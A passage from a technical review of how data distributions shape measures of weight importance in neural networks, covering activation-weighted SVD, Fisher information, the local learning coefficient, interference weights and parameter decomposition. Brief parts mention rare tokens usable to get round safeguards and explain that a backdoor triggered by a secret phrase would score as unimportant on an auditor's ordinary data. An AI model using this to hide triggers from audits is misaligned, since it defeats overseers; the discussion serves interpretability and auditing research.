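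The proof makes the strong assumption that there are far more missing directions than neurons. Smaller initial weights or enough regularization (a penalty on large weights) reduce the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise expect weight decay to push unused weights towards zero, so that a trained network responds little to unfamiliar directions. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) finds that noise in the missing directions also limits the leftover weights if there are enough training examples.

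Some unused structure stays unused even on inputs unlike the training data. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested their MNIST networks on pure noise, about 99% or more of the freedom in the second and third layers remained. Adding photographs of house numbers left at least 96.7% of it. A likely reason is that deeper layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, whereas an attacker controls the first layer's input directly. Neither test searched for the inputs most likely to expose a difference.

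In language models, tokens that hardly ever occurred in training can make the model produce garbled text, and Land and Bartolo warn that people could use them to get around safeguards. Vectors that weight decay has shrunk almost to zero can also disrupt further training. Liu and colleagues studied this in models such as Mamba, which carry information forward in a running state and multiply what they read from it by a gate computed from the current token. A near-zero vector closes the gate, so the next layer also receives almost nothing. Normalization then magnifies the gradient by up to 1,000 times per layer. The gradient can become too large for the training software to represent, and the software then sets the gradients for the whole batch to zero. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model on Telugu text, they lost about 20% of the steps this way. The fault does not affect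 a model that is running without being trained.

Edits to activations can also move them in directions that the data rarely use. In the last layer of GPT-2, Quemy found that pushing an activation along random directions changed the output about five times as much as pushing it the same distance along the eight directions with the most variance. Such edits may therefore trigger responses that ordinary text seldom produces.

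A network can also use its initial weights to fit its data. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) describes a network of 60 neurons that learned to fit five points. From small initial weights, the neurons gathered into two groups and produced a function with few bends. From large ones, the network fitted the points with its random initial neurons almost unchanged. Treating the second network's initial weights as leftovers and subtracting them would remove most of its mechanism.

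## How does a data distribution decide which weights matter?

Researchers need a measure of importance to separate the weights a network relies on from those left over from training. The simplest way to measure the importance of part of a layer is to remove it and see how much the layer's output changes, on average, over the data.

### Weighting by activations

Suppose a layer computes Wx and we replace W with a simpler matrix Ŵ. The error on one input is Mx, where M = W − Ŵ. Its squared length is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(xxᵀ)Mᵀ. Averaging over the data affects only the middle factor, so

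E|Mx|² = trace(MCMᵀ) = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^½‖²

Here C = E[xxᵀ] is the uncentred covariance of the activations x, C^½ is the matrix whose square is C, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. We don't subtract the average activation before computing C, because an activation that never varies still contributes to the output.

The formula can reverse a ranking of weights by size. Let W = diag(10, 1), so the layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 1.

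| Activation covariance C | Cost of removing the weight of 10 | Cost of removing the weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 100 | 1 |
| diag(0.0001, 1) | 0.01 | 1 |

Along a direction that the data never occupy, the cost is zero however large the weights are.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a common way to rank the parts of a matrix, expresses W as a sum of pieces σuvᵀ. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction v, scales it by σ, and outputs the result along another direction u. Keeping the k pieces with the largest σ gives the closest matrix to W that k such pieces can form. The calculation needs no data, but it ranks the pieces as if C were the identity matrix, with inputs spread equally in all directions.

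SVD-LLM, a method for compressing language models, replaces that assumption with measurements. It records activations on a sample of text, called the calibration set, finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = C, and decomposes WS instead of W. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) explains that the distance between WS and ŴS equals the error in the layer's output on the recorded activations. Dropping the smallest pieces of WS therefore causes the least error on that text.

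Compressing a model using one kind of text may do more damage to its performance on other kinds. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, compressed the language model LLaMA-7B with several calibration sets and tested each version on all of them. Performance fell whenever the test text came from a different set, most of all after calibration on specialized text such as maths problems. The top-ranked pieces were important on every dataset, but the importance of the lower-ranked ones depended heavily on the dataset. Calibration on Wikipedia articles could discard pieces that were essential for maths problems.

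### From a layer's output to the loss

A large change in one layer's output may hardly affect the network's predictions if later layers don't respond to it. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) therefore ranks pieces by their effect on the loss rather than by output error.

That approach goes back to around 1990, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, looked for a better way to prune networks than deleting the smallest weights. At a minimum of the training loss the slope is zero, so the effect of a small change depends on the curvature. Setting a weight w to zero raises the loss by about

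½hw²

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the training set. For a weight from neuron j to neuron i, each example contributes the squared activation of j times the curvature of the loss with respect to i's input. The score is therefore low if j is rarely active on the data, and also if the loss barely depends on i.

Le Cun and colleagues tested this on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten postcodes. Deleting the parameters with the lowest scores raised the loss much less than deleting the parameters with the smallest magnitudes. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in loss well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the prediction failed, partly because it ignored interactions between parameters. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*,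 included these interactions and reported that the earlier method often removed the wrong weights.

The choice of loss also affects which weights matter. Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a larger network based on the scores. This raised the squared error on the training set tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

### Fisher information

For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual measure of sensitivity is the Fisher information. If the model gives label or next token y the probability p(y|x), then

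F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, x comes from the data and y comes from the model's own predictions. If we change the weights by a small vector δ, the model's predictions move by about ½δᵀFδ on average, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The calculation needs inputs but no correct answers. If the model's probabilities match the true ones, F also equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so it describes the loss's curvature.

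A yes-or-no classifier with a single weight w outputs yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The Fisher information of w is the average of x²p(1 − p) over the inputs. An input of x = 1 contributes 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99. A weight can thus score low because its input is small or because p is already close to 0 or 1 on the inputs that use it.

F has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too large to store. Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* that F has 2 × 10¹⁵ entries for a single layer of Llama 2 7B with 45 million weights.

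A standard shortcut is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC. On one example, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product gaᵀ of the gradient g at the layer's output and the activation a at its input. If we change the matrix along a piece uvᵀ, log p changes at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The Fisher score of the piece is the average square of this rate, and K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

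E[(u·g)²(v·a)²] ≈ (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv)

The matrix A = E[aaᵀ] is again the activation covariance, and G = E[ggᵀ] is the corresponding matrix for the output gradients. For the Llama layer, A and G together have about 138 million entries.

The approximation is inaccurate when the two factors are related. Suppose v·a and u·g each equal 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The true score is 0.01 if they equal 1 on the same inputs and 0 if they never equal 1 together, but K-FAC gives 0.0001 in both cases. Chekalina and colleagues instead choose their two factors to fit the Fisher matrix as closely as possible, but find that a single pair can still leave a noticeable share of the curvature unexplained in some layers.

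They also compared ways of weighting the SVD when compressing a chat version of Llama 2 7B. One method, FWSVD, comes from *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022). It weights the SVD by Fisher information because plain SVD does not account for how much each parameter affects the predictions. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better and the original model scores 6.9.

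| Method | Weighting | 20% of parameters removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FWSVD | One Fisher score per row of the matrix | 66.2 | 9,286 |
| ASVD | Size of each input activation | 18.3 | 2,992 |
| SVD-LLM | Full activation covariance | 12.1 | 25.2 |
| Chekalina and colleagues | Full Fisher factors for inputs and outputs | 11.1 | 16.7 |

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weighting, because the methods also differ in how they divide the compression among layers. In a test on BERT, a smaller language model, plain SVD and the two-sided Fisher weighting both averaged 0.77 on a set of language tasks under the lightest compression. At 23% compression, the two-sided weighting scored 0.75 and plain SVD 0.65. ASVD scored only 0.51, so crude data weighting can be worse than none.

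Using both factors still requires choosing the text. *GA-SVD* (2026) collects its statistics on text generated by a compressed version of the model, since such text will be the model's input when it continues its own output.

### What a model loses without its low-curvature directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to find out what the low-scoring parts of a language model do. They ran OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens and computed A and G for its MLP layers. Each pairing of an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of A gives a piece uvᵀ. They ranked the pieces by K-FAC score and kept the top ones until these accounted for 60% of the total. They then deleted the rest from two of the weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. A piece's score doesn't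 depend on how large the matrix's own weights are along it, so this ranking differs from ranking pieces by how much removing them would raise the loss.

| Ability | Example | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | Trivia questions with the relevant article | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | Trivia questions alone | 74–86% |
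| Arithmetic | School word problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | Passages from the training data | 3–16% |

The damage could be very specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Recall of common facts was damaged least. Accuracy in naming countries' largest cities barely changed, while accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

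Merullo and colleagues explain that different memorized passages depend on different directions in the weights, so each direction has low curvature when averaged over millions of tokens. A mechanism that many inputs share gets a contribution from all of them. Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature, and this still holds for each passage separately, because a small change in the weights can easily make a model fail to recite a passage it has memorized.

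A low score here means that few inputs in the sample need the direction, though it may be essential for those few. The directions that arithmetic uses would presumably score higher on a sample of arithmetic, much as Zhu and colleagues found a different set of important pieces on maths problems. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the low-scoring directions contain memorized sums or a precise method of calculation that only arithmetic needs.

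Plain SVD, which ranks pieces without using data, did nearly as well on this model. The original model could reproduce almost all of the test passages from memory.

| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The two edits differed more in other tests. In the 1-billion-parameter version of the model, 27.7% of the quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6% survived the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with false labels on 10% of its training images. Both edits cut the share of false labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and only to 67.8% with SVD. The researchers suggest that SVD works when a matrix happens to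 have its largest weights along the directions where activations are largest, though they did not test this directly. Choosing which layers to edit also required examples of memorized text, so neither edit was independent of data in practice.

### Comparing attention heads

Researchers also need to know which directions matter when they compare two parts of a network. Each attention head reads from some directions of the residual stream, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures whether two heads read the same information. For each head, let W be the product of its output and value matrices. The matrix WᵀW shows how strongly the head reads from each direction, and the cosine similarity between two such matrices measures how much the heads overlap in what they read.

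Comparing heads by their weights alone can be misleading. Suppose one head reads x₁ with a weight of 10 and x₂ with a weight of 1, while another reads x₁ with a weight of 10 and x₃ with a weight of 1. The similarity of their weights is almost 1, but if x₁ hardly varies on the data, the heads carry almost entirely different information. The paper therefore finds the principal axes of the activations, the perpendicular directions that best describe their variation, and scales W along each axis by the spread of the data. If x₁ has a variance of 0.0001 and x₂ and x₃ each have a variance of 1, the similarity falls to almost 0.

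Unlike C, this weighting subtracts the average activation. An activation that always equals 10 adds 100 to C but nothing to the variance. Subtracting the average is appropriate for comparing the information that heads carry, since a constant carries none, but it would be wrong for predicting the effect of deleting the weights.

A similarity score also needs a baseline. Pairs of random heads of the size used in the paper, with 128 dimensions in a residual stream of 768, have an average similarity of 0.14. Data weighting can raise this baseline because activations that concentrate in a few directions make unrelated heads look alike. No formula gives the weighted baseline, so the researchers estimate it by applying the same weighting to random matrices.

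They applied the measure to a group of heads in one layer that all attend to the previous token. Compared with random heads, these heads' reading directions overlapped about as much or slightly less, and their writing directions about as much or slightly more. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the heads collect different information. For a second behaviour, attention to punctuation and other text boundaries, they computed the weighting only from tokens where the relevant part of the weights was needed. Two heads can therefore be more similar for one behaviour than for another, even though their weights are fixed.

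### What an average hides

Suppose removing a component changes the output by 100 on one input in a billion and has no effect on the others. The average squared change is 10,000/10⁹, or 0.00001. For a component whose removal changes every output by only 0.01, the average is 0.0001, ten times as much. Pruning the components with the lowest average first would therefore remove the one with the rare, large effect before the other.

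The score is also hard to measure. A sample of 20 million inputs, the same as the number of tokens Merullo and colleagues used, has only about a 2% chance of including the rare case, so the measured score would usually be exactly zero. If the case appeared once, the measured score would be 0.0005, which is 50 times too high.

Averages can also hide less rare failures. Zhu and colleagues measured a compressed model's perplexity on separate blocks of 2,048 tokens. It rose by a similar amount on most blocks, but a few that the original model predicted well had sharp increases that did not show in the overall average.

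The average can still forecast ordinary use correctly. But if an attacker supplies the rare input every time, the average squared change is 10,000, even though the weights haven't changed. Certificates avoid this problem by bounding the largest change over a set of inputs, which takes much more computation.

### When the curvature is zero

Optimal Brain Damage and Fisher scores both treat the effect of a small change in the weights as quadratic. Singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings give the same function, objects that the loss of a neural network often isn't quadratic near a minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate this with two losses:

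L₁ = w₁² + w₂²  and  L₂ = w₁²w₂⁴

At (0, 0), every second derivative of L₂ is zero, so neither weight matters by a quadratic measure. Changing one weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1.

Their alternative is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For L₁, λ is 1, and for L₂ it is 1/4. A lower λ means that more settings are nearly as good, so specifying one of them takes less information. If the loss is quadratic in some weights and doesn't depend on the others, λ is half the number of weights that matter. Unlike a ranking by weight size, the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the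 network's parameters.

As Lau and colleagues note, this exponent, λ, still depends on the data, because the loss is an average over them. Take the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared error. If x₂ is always zero, only one weight matters and λ is 1/2. If x₂ varies independently of x₁, λ is 1, even if x₂ is non-zero on only one input in a billion. The exact LLC therefore includes the effect of rare inputs that an average score would neglect, but it doesn't show that w₂ matters less often than w₁. The fixed-tolerance version that Bushnaq and colleagues proposed does depend on frequency, since an effect too small to exceed the tolerance doesn't count.

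Researchers have to estimate the LLC from a finite sample. Lau and colleagues run a noisy form of gradient descent that stays near the trained weights, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimates were accurate for networks of linear layers with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true value. For ordinary networks the true value is unknown, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between similar models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) adds that such estimates can take many passes through the data to settle.

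The LLC is also a single number for a whole network and does not rank its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces refined versions to study individual attention heads. Two settings of the weights can have the same loss but make different mistakes, and the LLC treats them as equally good. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with the average squared difference from the original network's outputs. Under this measure, two settings are equivalent only if they give the same output on every training input.

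## Can large weights between interpretable features mislead?

Weights are easier to read when they connect units with clear meanings, and researchers can rewrite a transformer in that form. Suppose that an active feature adds a vector d to the residual stream, and that a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with a vector e. Each unit of the first feature's activation then adds

V = e·d

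to the second feature's input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call V a virtual weight, because it comes from multiplying the model's matrices together and is not itself one of the model's parameters. It has the same value on every input, so a table of virtual weights might seem to describe how the features affect each other in general. However, some of the largest entries can connect features that have nothing to do with each other.

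### Why unrelated features get connected

Suppose a network only has to pass three features on to three matching features in the next layer. With three dimensions, it can use a virtual weight of 1 between each matching pair and 0 everywhere else. With two dimensions, the three feature directions have to lie in a plane. If they are 120 degrees apart, the virtual weight between each non-matching pair is −0.5.

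These weights don't indicate how the features are related. They don't affect the output when only one feature is active, because the later features receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If two features are active at once, however, each of their counterparts receives 0.5 instead of 1.

The same constraint applies to larger networks. Suppose 4,096 features pass through 256 dimensions, each to one counterpart with a weight of 1. The table of virtual weights then has a rank of at most 256, so its squared entries add up to at least 4,096²/256, or 65,536. The useful weights contribute only 4,096. The other 16.8 million entries must account for the rest, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.06. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, the largest of the 4,095 unwanted weights into a given feature will be about 0.2. A useful connection weaker than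 that would be hard to pick out by size. Finding better features wouldn't help, because each feature in this example already has a single meaning.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose conclusions they hold with low confidence. They trained small networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. To find out which virtual weights mattered, they removed each one and measured the change in loss. When they compared two networks trained from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the unwanted weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in one-layer language models in 2023.

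In those language models, useful and unwanted weights could also be the same size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a second kind of network to imitate a sparse circuit with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The circuit had only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections, but the network had to squeeze them through 16 dimensions. The sizes of useful and unwanted weights then overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them.

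The note offers two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have without the bottleneck. The second classifies the whole weight by how removing it changes the loss. If a useful weight is 1.2 and its ideal value is 1, then 0.2 of it is interference under the first definition and none of it is under the second. Both definitions need data in a trained model, the first because the ideal values would have to come from training and the second because it depends on the loss.

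### Connections that never act

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found the same problem in larger models. They trained transcoders to stand in for the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model and computed the virtual weights between the transcoders' features. One feature makes the model more likely to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

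They then checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Such a weight probably never affects the model's behaviour on this text, although a larger sample might have included a few tokens where it does. A strong negative weight is harder to judge, because it may be why the two features are never active together.

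To filter out unused connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight Vᵢⱼ by a measure of how often its source i and target j are active together. They used two versions, called expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

ERA = E[aᵢ·1(aⱼ > 0)]·Vᵢⱼ

TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ])·Vᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and target, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the source's average direct contribution while the target is active. TWERA counts strong activations of the target more heavily, because weak activations often have several unrelated causes. In the following examples, every activation is 0 or 1 and the source is active on 1% of tokens.

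| Relation between source and target | Virtual weight | Target active | Both active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together by chance | 2 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Source switches target off | −2 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Target active only with source | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| Independent | 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

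Both scores correctly discard the first connection, but they also discard the second connection, which is very important. Ameisen and colleagues found connections like the second in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, where features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. TWERA also ranks the fourth connection above the fifth, although the fourth has a weight 20 times smaller. In the 18-layer model, sorting by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but it also moved many extremely small virtual weights to the top because the features they connect were so often active together.

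Another solution is to study only the features involved in a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues selected the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without any reweighting. For instance, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers that end in 5. The researchers computed the weights by matrix multiplication alone, but they used data to choose which ones to examine.

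### A small transformer with 331 million virtual weights

To measure what individual virtual weights do, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens from documents labelled as English or code. The model has no normalization, so the paths between its parts are fixed products of matrices. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and computed all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

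This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for every parameter. For example, the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions have 21 million direct connections to the 4,096 logits. Almost all of these come from two matrices with about a million numbers each, so they can't vary independently.

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight w two scores. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, which they estimated with Fisher information. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, the formula is

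effectiveness = ½w²·E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. When s is 1, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02, or 10,000 times as much. For weights that lead to a feature, the researchers calculated whether the feature would still be active without the weight. Unlike ERA and TWERA, effectiveness therefore gives credit to weights that switch features off.

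The second score, helpfulness, is the average increase in loss after removing the weight. For weights that lead to a logit, it is exactly

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1(target token comes next)]

If w is positive, the weight takes probability away from every other token, and the first term is what the model gains when the weight is removed. The second term is what the model loses by that removal when the target was the right answer. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, because the model does better without it. Turner and colleagues call weights that are either harmful or irrelevant interference weights.

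### When large weights mislead

When the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, the last token before the final "E" is "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them, but it rarely does because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to keep its probability negligible. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by a few other plausible capital-letter endings.

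The finding is convincing because the weight connects one token to another. Nobody had to discover the tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the finding.

Sorting by size works well for other features. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

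One feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but some other harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

Large weights can mislead even without interference. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Together they never supply more than about 30% of the input required to activate the feature. The weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. The most important weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. Attention detects that the text is code and would activate the feature at both spaces and line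 breaks, but the negative weights keep it off at spaces. Turner and colleagues found this by examining the most effective weights and then measuring the feature's inputs on 271 texts.

To see how common these patterns are, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights on a billion tokens. The least effective weights barely affected the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective ones were all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. The gap in size between helpful and harmful weights was smaller and less consistent.

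### How many of the weights does the model need?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and tested the model on new text. Its loss was 3.38 nats per token before pruning, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. (An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1% less probability, on a geometric average.)

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
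|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage than following the effectiveness ranking. But even with that ranking, the model was badly damaged once 99% of the virtual weights were removed, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters. Removing 85% still leaves about 50 million weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

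Turner and colleagues doubt that any other score would do much better. Helpfulness measures a weight's value directly, and in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Tens of percent still do when only values statistically distinguishable from zero are counted, about as many as remain after pruning by effectiveness. The researchers therefore blame the choice of units. If the model handles whole groups of tokens alike, such as all the tokens of one language, a description in terms of groups would need far fewer connections than one in terms of single tokens.

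Better pruning may be possible, because most of the helpful weights in the paper's sample help very little. About 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share would be about 8 million weights, which is far fewer to read than 50 million but still nearly three times the original number of parameters.

Helpfulness is also measured one weight at a time. Suppose one weight raises a wrong token's logit by 2, another lowers it by 2, and the token's probability is 1%. Removing only the first weight lowers the loss by 0.009, so it counts as harmful, while removing only the second raises the loss by 0.06, so it counts as helpful. Removing both leaves the loss unchanged. Some helpful weights may therefore be useful only because they cancel interference, and a method that evaluates weights as a group could discard them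 along with the interference.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, tried such a method on a version of the 128-feature toy network. They used gradient descent to learn an order in which to keep the virtual weights, so that the network would perform well however many it kept. The learned order worked much better than sorting by size, ERA or TWERA, and removing the worst weights gave the network a lower loss than it had when complete. The result shows that better scoring can help in a network with a known sparse circuit, but not that the 2.9-million-parameter transformer contains such a circuit in terms of tokens and transcoder features.

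Another way to choose units is to split the parameters into components. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between these components, because they also communicate through the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that nobody has tested whether such methods separate circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known.

### Harmful on which data?

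An interference weight is as much a part of the network's computation as any other weight. Olah and colleagues say that such weights are real connections but "essentially noise", because they don't lower the loss. The loss is an average over data, however. Take a weight that raises a token's logit by 2 in contexts where the model gives that token a probability of 1%. The formula for helpfulness gives these results:

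| How often the token actually comes next | Helpfulness of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 |
| 0.43% | 0 |
| 0.1% | −0.007 |
| Never | −0.009 |

The weight and the model's predictions are identical in all four rows. On the training data, the weight from "IN" to "utions" belongs in the last row, but it would help on text that contained "DIMINutions" split in the right place. The Arabic-script weights of the French feature might help on text that switches between French and Arabic, which must be rare among documents labelled as English or code. Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only on the kind of text they trained the model on, so we don't know for how many weights it would change sign on other text.

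Overlap between features can also be useful on one dataset and harmful on another. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that each feature helps reconstruct the others. For example, if "Paris" and "France" usually appear together, a positive weight between them strengthens a correct signal, but the same weight adds an error on text where only one of them appears.

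An attacker can choose inputs that make many small interference weights act at once. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, about half of the unwanted weights into a given feature are positive. If an input activates the source features of all these positive weights at a strength of 0.01, their total effect is about 1, as much as the feature's proper source contributes at full strength. Ordinary inputs rarely do this, because few features are active at a time and their effects partly cancel.

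Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether real attacks work this way. They trained small linear classifiers with three times as many classes as hidden dimensions, then calculated from the weights alone which small change to an input would most favour a wrong class. Attacks found by a standard search method had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with these predictions. The researchers also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, though they regard superposition as only one possible cause of such attacks.

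Training can reduce this weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks that, like the first toy model, pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. Training on both ordinary and attacked inputs reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks they compared closely, average interference was half as large in the network trained this way. They suggest that ordinary training keeps interference low on average, while training against attacks lowers it in the worst case. Their evidence from a full-sized image classifier is indirect, because nobody can measure superposition exactly in such a network.

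Olah and colleagues think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can probably ignore interference weights, but they say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". One difficulty is that the person who scores the weights may not have the data that shaped them. If someone trains a model to misbehave after a secret phrase, the weights that detect the phrase lower the loss on that person's data. On an auditor's sample of ordinary text, the same weights would connect features that are never active together, and ERA, TWERA and effectiveness would all score them zero.

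## How does the choice of data shape parameter components?

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components, each meant to be one mechanism. There are infinitely many ways to divide the same weights, and existing methods use data to choose among them. A method can therefore find different components in the same network when it is given different data.

### Which requirements need data

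In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), Braun and colleagues look for simple components that add up to the network's weights, only a few of which are needed on any one input. APD runs the network on a training input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then keeps only the top few and adjusts them until they reproduce the output on their own. Like its successors, APD relies on the assumption that mechanisms add up in the weights, which may not hold in large models. Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so the method is practical only for very small networks.

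Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads from one direction, V, and writes to another, U, as in SVD. SPD, unlike SVD, can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so it can separate features in superposition.

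SPD also trains small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. It multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a lower g lets the subcomponent shrink more, and then checks whether the output stays the same. A penalty on g keeps it low unless shrinking the subcomponent would change the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the latest version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD tries random ablations and also searches for the most damaging ones. The part of a weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out is called Δ, and its importance is always zero. VPD's loss has five terms.

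| What the term penalizes | Needs inputs? |
|---|---|
| The size of Δ | No |
| Changes in the output under random ablations | Yes |
| Changes in the output under adversarial ablations | Yes |
| High causal importance | Yes |
| Subcomponents that many inputs need | Yes |

In APD and SPD, only the loss term that makes the components sum to the weights can be computed without inputs. The other terms are averaged over training data, including APD's penalty on complicated components, which counts only the components used on the current input. SPD and VPD fix the rank-one form in advance, but this doesn't determine the components, because a matrix of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

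### One matrix, three decompositions

Suppose a network passes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, through the 2×2 identity matrix, and a linear readout then outputs both. No later nonlinearity can cancel an error, so removing a piece of the matrix changes the output unless that piece returns zero. The best way to split the matrix therefore depends on the inputs.

If only one number is non-zero at a time, as in (3, 0) or (0, 2), the matrix splits into one component that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂. Each input needs only one of them. No other split does as well, because a component that we can remove on (3, 0) must not read x₁.

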